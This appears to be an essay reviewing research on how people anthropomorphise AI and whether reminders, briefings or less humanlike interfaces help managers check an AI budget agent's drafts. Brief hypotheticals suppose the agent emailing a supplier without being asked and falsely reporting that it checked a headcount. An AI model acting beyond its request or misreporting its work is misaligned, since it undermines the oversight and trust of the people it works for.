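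These results show that people often prefer a mechanical explanation when offered one. But a person who moves the slider without time pressure may have thought of the mental explanation first and then rejected it. To find out, researchers have to look at what happens before the final answer.

### A quick guess, corrected later

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people usually explain non-human agents in human terms first and correct those explanations afterwards, if at all, because they know a great deal about being human and have no experience of being anything else. Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, summarise three factors that Epley and his co-authors thought would influence whether people settle on a human explanation. The first is whether a person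 can call to mind a non-human way of explaining the agent. The second is the need to understand and deal with the agent effectively, which they called effectance. The third is the need for company, since lonely people have less reason to correct a guess that provides it.

Suppose the budget agent emails a supplier without being asked. The manager first assumes it was trying to help, since that is why a colleague would have done it. The manager might then remember that the agent treats every unanswered question in its files as a task, which explains the email better. But the manager can make this correction only if they know that fact, have time to think of it, and care enough to do so.

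The theory therefore implies that "don't think of it as a person" is a weak instruction, because it gives a manager who knows nothing about how the agent works no other way to explain what it does. A specific fact, such as how the agent handles unanswered questions, should help more. The manager also hears the instruction in a training session but has to make the correction at ten to twelve, with several budgets still waiting. And because people want an explanation when an agent does something strange, the manager may be most tempted to explain it in human terms when an accurate explanation is most needed.

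Researchers test whether busy people attribute minds more readily by adding *cognitive load*, a second task that takes up attention or memory. Spatola and Chaminade (2022) did this in three experiments in which people watched a robot, reported in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot. The automatic path of anthropomorphism*. From the first two, they concluded that switching from a social to a physical way of thinking about the robot uses mental resources. In the third, they varied whether people considered what the robot was doing or why, and concluded that explicitly focusing on intentions also biases the process. Asking reviewers "Why did the agent do this?" on a form might therefore undermine a firm's instruction not to anthropomorphise the agent.

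*Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) examined the timing more closely, using scenes from the InStance test. In the first of four experiments, participants saw one description and then decided whether a second one fitted better. In the other three, they chose between two descriptions while remembering a simple or complicated pattern of squares for part of the time.

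| Experiment | People | When they had to remember the pattern | Speed | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | Never | Switching to a mental description was 0.37 seconds faster than switching to a mechanical one | No difference |
| 2 | 72 | While watching and choosing | Mental choices were 0.21 seconds faster with the complicated pattern, with no reliable difference for the simple one | No difference |
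| 3 | 72 | Only while choosing | No reliable difference | No difference |
| 4 | 72 | Only while watching | Mental choices were 0.40 seconds faster with the complicated pattern, with no reliable difference for the simple one | Slightly more mental choices with the complicated pattern |

These results support a modest version of the theory, in which mental descriptions come to mind a little more easily, particularly when people are busy while they take in the scene. But load hardly changed which description people chose, and the small change in the fourth experiment only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers combined speed and choice into one score, load had no significant effect in that experiment. In the three experiments with load, participants also couldn't answer until three seconds after the descriptions appeared, so it is hard to treat their answers as snap judgements.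 Taking an extra 0.4 seconds to find the mechanical explanation wouldn't matter to a manager who spends two minutes on a budget line, unless the manager stopped at the first explanation that seemed good enough.

Spatola and colleagues think people form the mental interpretation faster, and involuntarily, but can then switch to the mechanical one. Their data fit this, since participants under load kept choosing mechanical descriptions.

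Two other studies of cognitive load give the theory limited support. Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz (2024), in *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, had 32 people pass a Lego brick back and forth with a robot arm, with and without an eight-digit number to remember. Among people remembering the number, those who reported more mental effort also rated the robot as more sociable. But this correlation may arise because some people give high ratings on any scale, and the researchers didn't report whether remembering the number raised the average sociability rating, as the theory predicts. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, 25 people judged how human a virtual character was from the way it followed their gaze. Adding a second task did not significantly change their judgements.

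### When more thought means more mind

Baker and colleagues question the order of events in the theory. They argue that people sometimes start by sharply distinguishing living things from machines, and attribute a mind to a machine only after further thought.

Some of the evidence comes from earlier experiments in which people predicted what a human, a computer and a robot would do. In one scenario, an agent picks one of two objects, and then someone swaps the objects' positions. An agent that wanted that object should reach for it in its new place, while one that merely repeats a movement should go back to the old place. Participants strongly distinguished the human from both machines. They attributed more of a goal to the robot only after closely watching it make a series of choices. In a related study, people who answered faster distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than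 those who answered slowly. If everyone first treated the machines as human and then corrected themselves, the faster answers should have been more anthropomorphic.

Baker and colleagues suspected that *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, prompts people to think again. In two experiments, with 123 and 115 participants, people wrote arguments for or against a widely held belief, then watched a 34-second video in which a woman who can't find her keys turns to see a small robot holding some. In the first experiment, the belief was that God exists. In the second, some participants argued about God and others about whether baseball is America's national sport. The researchers expected arguing against a widely held belief to create dissonance and so lead people to see more mind in the robot.

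People who reported more dissonance attributed more mind to the robot in both experiments. The results did not support the rest of the hypothesis. Which side people argued had no detectable effect on their dissonance in either experiment, so the link between dissonance and mind attribution is only correlational, and something else could explain it. Arguing against the belief went with less mind attribution in the first experiment and more in the second. People attributed little mind to the robot in both experiments, with averages of 2.5 and 3.1 on a seven-point scale.

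The earlier findings on speed are more troubling for the theory of quick guesses, but the InStance data also hint against it. The researchers who revised that test expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to correct their first impressions and so prefer mechanical descriptions. Among their 353 participants, those people leaned slightly towards mental descriptions instead, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 for the two groups of scenes.

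Thinking more about a machine may move people towards whatever its behaviour suggests. In an earlier study that Baker and colleagues describe, people worked beside a robot that plainly couldn't perceive the simulated casualties around it, and those who felt more dissonance attributed less mind to computers. The budget agent, by contrast, writes fluent commentary and answers questions about it, so a firm that tells its managers to think hard about what the agent is could make them more impressed by it.

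### Treating a robot as a character

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, discuss why people interact with social robots as if they were real agents while knowing that they are mechanical artefacts. Other accounts tend to explain this as a mistake, but Clark and Fischer think people treat such a robot as a depiction of an agent. Similarly, someone watching *Titanic* can worry about Jack while knowing that Leonardo DiCaprio is an actor, without contradiction, because the worry is about the character he plays.

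On this view, the firm is reminding managers of something they already know. Telling a cinema audience that Jack isn't real would likewise neither correct a false belief nor stop anyone worrying about him. Being polite to an agent would show only that the manager was following the depiction. This resembles the idea that users of a language model deal with a character called the Assistant, but Clark and Fischer are explaining what people do, regardless of what is true of the machine.

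In published commentaries, critics of the account that compares robots to film characters replied that people often treat robots as actual agents during an interaction, and that quick, partly automatic processes shape how people talk to robots more than the account allows. The comparison is also weaker for agents that do real work, such as emailing suppliers, because a film character does nothing on the audience's behalf. A manager may understand that an agent is a sort of character and still believe its report that it checked the headcount. The manager's mistake is then to trust the report, which a reminder that the agent isn't a person doesn't address.

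### What this means for the instruction

The evidence that people attribute minds without intending to is good for moving shapes and reasonable for robots in social scenes. The evidence on whether people are aware of doing so is mixed. Besides the denials that Nass and his co-authors collected, *Human- or object-like?* found no linear relationship between how people visually process pictures of humanoid robots and how much they say they anthropomorphise them. A manager's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to their quicker reactions. On whether attributing minds takes effort, the best experiments found that a mental description comes slightly faster to busy people, but Baker and colleagues cite contrary evidence.

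There is little evidence that people cannot control whether they attribute a mind to a machine. In the original InStance study, people chose mechanical explanations more often than not, and people treat the same machine differently when they are told something different about what is behind it. But none of these experiments asked people to stop seeing a mind and then checked whether they had, so the evidence for control is indirect. The finance manager can probably describe the agent as software when asked, but it is less certain that the manager will think of it that way an hour later without being prompted.

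Nearly all of this research used shapes, desktop computers or robots, and none of the participants was responsible for an agent's work. The effects could be stronger or weaker with language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that social responses should still apply to chatbots, because they are relatively new and give much richer social cues than a desktop computer. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) examines whether people and chatbots come to use more similar language as they talk, as people do with one another. Even clear evidence of this would be hard to interpret, because earlier researchers found that people copied a computer's phrasing more than a human's, and thought they were making allowances for a partner they considered limited. A manager who starts to write like the agent may therefore be treating it as a colleague, or may have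 concluded that it needs things put simply.

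## Experiments that tell people what an AI is

A direct test of the firm's advice would give the instruction to only some reviewers and compare the errors and false alarms. Nobody seems to have run one with language models or the agents built on them. Such a trial may exist in the older research on robots, though it probably didn't involve checking a written draft. The nearest experiments tell people something about what an AI is, then measure what they believe, what they trust or which answers they accept.

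Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and collect many proposals for reducing anthropomorphism, including different wording, notices, lessons and laws. They conclude that the effectiveness of any one proposal "ultimately requires empirical evaluation". They also think that researchers should judge these measures by the harms they prevent, not just by how much less human the AI seems afterwards, but few experiments measure those harms.

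### Videos about machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this question. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults who were not AI specialists to watch one of three short videos or no video. The "machine" video explained that a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. The "tool" video showed what people can use models for, such as summarising text. The "companion" video suggested that models could be social partners, able to connect with people. These three descriptions draw partly on Dennett's stances. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

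Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Ratings averaged 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. They may still have guessed what answer the researchers expected.

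The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings below those of people who had watched nothing. This result matters more for the firm, whose instruction is meant to reduce beliefs managers already hold. One reason may be that some ratings had hardly any room to fall. Outside the companion group, people rated emotional capacities at 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale. But they rated cognitive capacities at 4.47, and an explanation of next-word prediction didn't lower those either. Perhaps it shouldn't have, since someone who knows exactly how a model works may still correctly say that it "remembers" the start of a conversation.

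The videos also affected trust, but in the opposite direction to what people giving the advice would expect. People trusted a model's output most after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and least after the companion video (4.31). Compared with people who watched no video, those who watched the tool or machine video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, and those who watched the machine video also felt more warmly about language models. The tool video showed useful applications, which could raise trust by itself, so the result doesn't prove that the word "tool" makes people complacent. But a firm can't assume that telling managers "it's only software" will make them warier.

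All three videos made people more confident in their ratings, including the two videos that hadn't changed those ratings. A training session could likewise make managers more confident in their view of the agent without changing that view.

### Did the videos change which answers people accepted?

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 new participants, who watched the same videos or none. This time people also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question they saw a response of about 100 words from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of the responses reached the wrong answer and half contradicted themselves, and each person saw two responses of every combination. One contradictory response said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the authorities have banned diving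 there.

The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's answer matched Theta's. People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video made no detectable difference (the four groups ranged from 74.4% to 76.6%). The companion video had again raised mind attribution, so it changed what people believed about language models without detectably changing their reliance. That counts against the second link in the firm's reasoning, from belief to behaviour, though only for a small change of belief and a quiz with nothing at stake. The study could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

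Overall agreement with Theta was a poor measure of how carefully people checked its answers, because even careful people had little means of telling whether an answer was right. They agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. If rejecting an answer counts as flagging an error, they did slightly worse than guessing. The difference between the two agreement rates fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers suspect that people began with mistaken beliefs about these topics.

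Contradictions are different because a careful reader can find them without knowing anything about Port Royal, just as a reader can spot the problem in a budget that shows headcount falling on page two but adds salaries for new staff on page nine. Contradictions reduced agreement from 85% to 62% across all participants, and to 57% among those who had watched the machine video. The 62% includes the machine group, so the other three groups must have averaged roughly 64%.

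The machine group also accepted slightly more of the consistent answers, so its members had not simply become more suspicious. Applying the measure d′ to the group averages gives a rough idea of how well people separated contradictory answers from consistent ones:

| Group | Consistent answers rejected | Contradictory answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 15% | 38% | 0.7 |
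| Machine video | 13% | 43% | 1.0 |

This looks like the discerning kind of improvement, but it isn't yet better error detection. Half of the contradictory responses reached the right answer, so someone who rejected all of them would have been wrong half the time. The finance manager is better placed, because a manager who notices that two pages disagree can look up the headcount instead of choosing between the two answers.

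### How much weight the machine result can bear

The difference between the machine group and the others is an *interaction*. The video had no detectable effect on agreement overall, but it changed how strongly people reacted to contradictions. A single interaction deserves suspicion, because researchers who find no main effect can often find an interaction somewhere if they try enough combinations.

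Chen and colleagues included this effect in the statistical model they registered before collecting data, which gives some protection against a chance finding, although they describe looking at it as a further exploration. For the machine video, the probability of a result at least this strong by chance was 0.004. Adjusting for the fact that any of three videos might have stood out raises that to about 0.012, which is still fairly low.

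The size of this effect is much less certain. In the machine group, contradictions reduced the odds of agreement by an estimated 44% more than they did among people who had watched nothing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 63%. Each person saw four contradictory responses, so a drop of seven percentage points means about one extra rejection for every four people. Half of Theta's responses were contradictory, far more than a supervisor would normally see, and Chen and colleagues accept that the videos might work differently with a more reliable system. They replicated the finding on mind attribution with new participants, but nobody has yet replicated this one.

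Even if the effect is real, it doesn't clearly support telling people not to anthropomorphise. The machine video hadn't lowered mind attribution in the first experiment, and its effect on those ratings didn't detectably change in the second. So the extra caution is unlikely to come from a weaker belief that the model has a mind. A simpler explanation is that the video taught people something useful. People who have just learned that a model produces text one word at a time have a reason to expect a fluent paragraph to become incoherent. This fits Epley and his co-authors' theory that people need another way to explain a machine before they can stop explaining it in human terms. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one group only the instruction not to anthropomorphise and another the account of next-word prediction.

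People's agreement depended more on what they saw in the responses than on what they had heard about models. Contradictions in the responses lowered agreement by 23 points. The task was modelled on a 308-participant experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and Liao, 2025), which also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent or the system gave sources. Explanations in general made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Requiring the budget agent to cite a source for each figure might therefore achieve more than reminding managers what the agent is.

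Using the system seems to have changed beliefs too. In the companion group, participants who rated Theta's kind of system after the eight questions rated its cognitive capacities lower (5.41) than those who did so before the questions (5.83). The tool group showed a similar fall, though there was no reliable difference across all four groups. Average cognitive ratings were also lower in August 2025 than in November 2024. Familiarity may explain that, but the researchers had also changed how they screened participants, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

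### Taking the human words out

A firm could edit its documents instead of trying to change its managers' beliefs, replacing phrases like "the agent understands the guidelines" with less human wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such editing in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products, and wrote two versions of each. Where one version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

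718 people read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace experts such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's likely power to that of nuclear weapons. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

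They analysed the results with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as probable if wording makes no difference as they are if it makes a difference of some plausible size. This is useful here because an ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect but can't provide evidence that there is none.

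With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly suggested that wording affected answers to the question about teachers.

The alarming articles changed readers' opinions about AI, so those opinions aren't generally too fixed for editing to shift. After reading the articles, people thought much less well of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The second result needs some caution, because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading and came in the same order for everyone. A tougher second set could have produced part of the fall. The comparison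 between the two wordings doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same questions.

However, the alarming articles clearly changed only those two outcomes. The evidence favoured no change on three others, including how much responsibility people assigned to an AI's users and to its developers, and was inconclusive on the remaining eight. If even a warning of catastrophe doesn't change whom people hold responsible, then finding that replacing "think" with "mechanisms" didn't either tells us little. So the experiment offers some evidence against critics' fear that human terms shift blame from companies to machines, but less than the Bayes factors alone suggest.

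Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. Those who had read the human-sounding articles about language models did not adopt more human terms than those who had read the plain ones, with a Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference. The evidence was weaker for both technologies together, with a Bayes factor of about 3. Sessions lasted 38 minutes on average, so the result may not hold over longer periods.

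Hou and colleagues' experiment bears only indirectly on the firm's advice, because it didn't ask whether AI has a mind and nobody in it checked any work. It does help make sense of the companion video, which changed what viewers believed by claiming that models may be able to connect with people. The edited articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment kept the original claims but used different words. The researchers suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style, but accept that years of exposure to human terms could have effects that one session can't reveal.

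An earlier experiment found a similar result for trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, wrote short pitches for 16 invented products, including a legal adviser, a language tutor and a surveillance drone. They showed 954 people pairs of products, one described in human terms and the other not, and asked which they would trust more or which would give better output. People chose the product described in human terms 51% of the time on both questions, which is not reliably different from half.

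People did prefer one kind of wording for some products. In the first round, they favoured human terms for two recommendation systems, one for hobbies and one for finances, and plain terms for drones. The preference about drones disappeared when the researchers changed the kind of human language used for each product, for example by replacing words about thinking with words about acting. Some of the differences were probably due to chance because there were so many comparisons.

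Many of those who chose an assistant that handled numbers over one that handled text wrote reasons such as "Computers are better with numbers than texts." This lends some support to the worry that a manager who thinks of the agent as software won't check its sums. But nobody in the experiment used any of the products, so it measured which description people found more trustworthy, not how they would have treated the output.

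### Notices that say "this is an AI"

Laws mostly require a simpler message, called *disclosure*, which tells users that they are dealing with an AI, either once or repeatedly. According to Freire and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires providers to inform people at the start of an interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is clear from the context. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. California requires a notice where someone might mistake a companion chatbot for a person, and repeated notices for minors.

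These rules are spreading. Twelve American states have laws on companion chatbots, with three in force by September 2026 and nine due to take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Some legislatures have gone beyond notices. A Californian law signed in September 2026 makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A New York law signed in October bars chatbots from flattering minors or simulating emotional relationships with them (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

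Legislators wrote these laws mainly to protect people from deception and unhealthy attachment, but the finance manager already knows that an AI drafted the budget. The European rule requires no notice in that case.

In an opinion article of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media technology, criticised repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the article. Laestadius says that "the evidence does not currently support" legislators' assumption that such reminders would make users less attached. People in relationships with chatbots form strong attachments even though they know the chatbot isn't human. Campos-Castillo says that some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder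 might deepen the attachment. Both researchers also fear that reminders could distress isolated people and, in extreme cases, encourage thoughts of suicide.

They are concerned with users' wellbeing, and they drew on other people's studies rather than testing reminders themselves. The risk of distress hardly applies to someone approving a budget. Their point about knowledge does apply, but their point about judgement might even work in the firm's favour. If people speak more freely to something that can't judge them, a manager who remembers that the agent has no feelings may find it easier to send back a third draft. No experiment seems to have tested this.

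A small experiment suggests the opposite about confiding. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes how 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They disclosed more to "Sam". The result is fragile with so few people, and the participants were discussing topics such as work and health, not seeking comfort from a companion they had chosen. It does show that a label can change behaviour when it changes what people think they are dealing with. The firm's reminder has no such advantage, because managers already know the agent is not human.

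Disclaimers may also lose their effect when they are repeated. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment that attached the same sentence to every piece of AI advice, reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. The researchers doubted that such a sentence would keep working over a long period because of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong. They expected disclaimers to work best with new users and in short or occasional sessions. The manager approves budgets every week and would soon stop noticing a banner above each draft. However, the sentence in the experiment told people what to do, whereas "this is an AI" leaves them to work out what follows from it.

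People who are told what an AI is may draw the wrong conclusion. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) examined what happens when StarCraft II players learn that the AI they face is superhuman. Some experienced players concluded that it was unbeatable and stopped trying to win, while others relied too heavily on what they had been told. The evidence is weak, since much of it comes from simulated players and only 32 real ones took part. But people will often take a statement about what an AI is as information about how good it is, so when a firm says "software" as a warning, users may hear a recommendation.

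### A briefing before use

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes going further than a notice. Freire and colleagues describe three ways he suggests to "break the illusion" that a chatbot is a genuine agent. The first is to brief people, before they begin using it at length, on what the system is, the limits of its apparent agency, and how its human-like cues may affect them. The second is to prompt users regularly to adjust the chatbot's personality, as players do with characters in role-playing games, so that they notice someone constructed it. The third is for the chatbot to drop its role occasionally and state that it is an AI playing a role.

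The second idea would be easy to adapt for the budget agent. Managers could switch its commentary from cautious to breezy and see the same figures presented with a different level of certainty. This would show them that the tone is a poor guide to the numbers, which is more useful than telling them the agent is not a person. Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers, though.

Birch is mainly worried that people will believe AI is conscious. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, he argues that millions of users will soon believe this because they seem to be talking to one continuing partner, when no such partner exists. He expects this impression to persist, so he wants to stop people from drawing conclusions from it. One critic replies, in *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, that the impression could keep harming users even if they never concluded that anything was conscious.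 The manager, for example, could firmly deny that the agent is conscious and still feel that they are dealing with the same colleague who promised last month to use the new headcount.

The content of such a briefing is also open to dispute. The claim that a language model cannot be a continuing partner depends on difficult questions about identity, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* challenges it. A firm that taught Birch's view would be asking managers to accept a contested philosophical position. Chen and colleagues' machine video avoided this problem by explaining how a model produces text. It seems to be the closest thing to Birch's briefing that anyone has tested, and it did not change mind attribution. Birch's version might work better because it would also explain how human-like cues affect people, which the video did not.

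More instruction doesn't reliably make people see an AI as less human-like. Freire and colleagues cite a study in which students spent a week in workshops programming Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Afterwards, the students thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they did not find it significantly less human-like.

A briefing can be useful to a supervisor, though, without changing their beliefs about minds. Suppose the budget agent keeps only what someone has saved in its files from one month to the next. A manager who knows this will check whether the new headcount is in the files, whatever they think the agent is.

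## Experiments that change how human an interface seems

A firm that doubts its managers will remember a briefing can instead remove the agent's name, stop it from writing "I" and delete its cheerful closing line. Managers then have no instruction to remember and less of a first impression to correct. In the Theta quiz, what people saw in the responses affected them more than any video did, which gives some reason to expect these changes to work better than a briefing. But they will improve managers' checking only if the agent's humanlike features were weakening it.

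### What designers can add or remove

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) sort human-like cues into four kinds. Perceptual cues are visible features, such as a face or an avatar. Linguistic cues include pronouns, politeness and tone. Behavioural cues are actions, such as pursuing a goal or adapting to the user, and cognitive cues are signs of reasoning, such as self-correction or doubt. Xiao and colleagues want designers to match the strength of these cues to what the system can do, which may mean adding some. A firm can't remove every cue, because an agent that makes plans and emails suppliers behaves somewhat like a person whatever it calls itself.

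Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *All Too Human?* that developers deliberately choose cues such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, but some human-like phrases are a by-product of training on human writing.

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest list of ways to remove such phrases. Of its 28 types of edit, 13 came only from asking 350 Americans to rewrite AI responses to seem less human. Two people assessed each response, and in about 80% of cases at least one of them found something human-like in it. The list records what people would change, but it doesn't show that readers find the edited responses less human. For example, one participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager to "a young AI", which still implies that it had a childhood. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed edits, only 5 had tested whether the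 edits reduced anthropomorphism.

The table below combines these edits with the cues that Akbulut and colleagues describe, and adds what each change might do to the finance manager's review:

| Cue | How to reduce it | Possible effect on the review |
|---|---|---|
| Name and picture | Use a product name and a plain icon | Little, unless the manager defers to "Alex" |
| Natural voice | Reply in text | Text is easier to reread and compare with a source |
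| Reply timing | Remove pauses and the "typing" icon | Saves a little time |
| "I", "my" and "we" | Write impersonally | May hide whether the agent or a colleague changed a figure |
| Claims of feeling or experience | Delete them, or state that an AI has none | Removes statements that say nothing about the budget |
| Warmth, praise and apologies | Delete greetings, compliments and sign-offs | May make it easier to reject a draft |
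| Words for thinking and doubt | Delete "I think" and "maybe" | Loses a warning that a figure is a guess |
| Opinions and advice | Delete them, or attribute them to a source | A source gives the manager something to check |
| Unrequested explanation | Delete it | May lose the note on where a figure came from |

Some of these edits would make the budget harder to check. Cheng and colleagues' participants deleted expressions of doubt because these suggested a mind to them, and extra explanation because it suggested a thought process. They also added references to sources, and expressions of doubt on matters of opinion. A firm that told its developers to make the agent "less human" could therefore get a draft with more sources or one with fewer warnings, depending on who did the editing.

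Participants also treated mistakes as human-like, and corrected typing errors and bad arithmetic to make the text seem more machine-like. Cheng and colleagues connect this with automation bias. If they are right, people may check a terse, mechanical draft less than a chatty one, even when the figures are identical.

### Design does change how human a chatbot seems

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) instructed one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave in human-like ways often and another to do so rarely. Each of 1,101 people talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first version averaged 4 and the second 3.25. That gap is 19% of the scale's range, whereas the companion video changed mind attribution by 6% of its scale. The comparison is rough because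 the two experiments used different questions, but redesigning a chatbot seems to have a bigger effect than describing one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had people describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, then used a program to estimate whether a human or a non-human pronoun would fit the description better. This avoids asking people to report their own attitudes. For the typical participant, a human pronoun was about four times as likely to fit as a non-human one after talking to the more human-like version, and still about three times as likely after talking to the version with most of its human touches removed.

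No participant talked to the ordinary version of Gemini, so the experiment can't establish how much a firm would gain by making its existing product less humanlike, as opposed to avoiding an exaggeratedly humanlike one.

A firm that made its agent less human-like would need to test it over a whole conversation. In simulated five-turn conversations with four AI systems from 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming a personal history or offering empathy. For nine of them, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. One such behaviour also made another more likely in the next reply. The behaviours were most common when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching, so a budget agent may show fewer of them.

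### More human, but no more trusted

If human-likeness makes people trust AI too much, people should trust a chatbot more when it is more human-like. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*.

They first had 1,100 people in ten countries, who knew it was a chatbot, chat with it for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards 68% rated it human-like and 75% rated it conscious. But when the researchers asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The high rating for consciousness may be largely due to the questionnaire raising the subject. If the firm's reminder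 denies that the agent is conscious, it may be denying something managers rarely think about.

In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil to one of four versions, varying presentation and sociability separately. The more human presentation included a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies of uneven length and speed. The more sociable versions showed warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions. Either change alone raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.2 on a five-point scale, and both together raised them by 0.39.

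To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth money and let them send any number to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever participants sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. People sent practically the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least, and the data rule out all but a small difference. People also wrote more messages to the more human-like version, so the design did affect their behaviour in other ways.

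This counts against a general link between human-likeness and trust, but the game differs from checking a budget. Participants deciding how many points to send had to judge how generous the chatbot would be, and the researchers had told them that it wanted to maximise its own points. Someone might expect it to keep the points and still believe what it said about headcount. However, people's stated trust, which included whether they believed its information, didn't rise overall either.

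Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust stayed level because the chatbot seemed no more capable. Ratings rose for seven of the ten qualities they asked about, but not for intelligence, competence or consciousness, so people apparently found the chatbot warmer without thinking it was better at its job. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because it didn't vary perceived competence.

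The results differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased stated trust, while in Japan the version with human presentation but little warmth reduced it. The researchers conclude that the risk depends on culture. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence on the overall average, because each version had only about 100 people per country. Six countries, three human-like versions and six outcomes also make 108 comparisons, and about five of these would look significant by chance even if design made no difference. A multinational firm therefore has reason to test its agent in more than one country, but not yet to use different designs in Brazil and Japan.

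### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

The split between warmth and competence also appears in research on who takes an AI's advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguished attributions of *intelligence* (capacities such as reasoning, planning and remembering) from attributions of *experience* (feelings such as fear, pleasure and guilt). Their 410 American participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities of each kind, and the ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

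The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often.

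Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT was. Their behaviour gave strong evidence against the common worry that people who see it as conscious will defer to it more. Those people did say that they trusted ChatGPT more in general, so a survey of trust alone would have supported the worry.

These results suggest that the firm's instruction is poorly aimed. "It's only software" mostly denies that the agent has feelings. Few people strongly attribute feelings to ChatGPT, and doing so went with taking less of its advice. A manager can accept the instruction and still believe that the agent is good at planning and remembering. That belief was more strongly linked to advice-taking, and the video about next-word prediction didn't lower it.

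However, Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs without changing them, so the correlations don't prove that lowering attributed intelligence would make anyone more careful. People who already find ChatGPT useful may both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. Taking the advice also wasn't necessarily a mistake, and participants had no way to find out whether it was. The researchers had secretly drawn the advice from earlier participants' answers, which were right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people's own first answers. When the two disagreed, one had to be right, so switching was about as likely to help as to hurt. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 62.7% to 63.1%.

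### Friendly wrong answers

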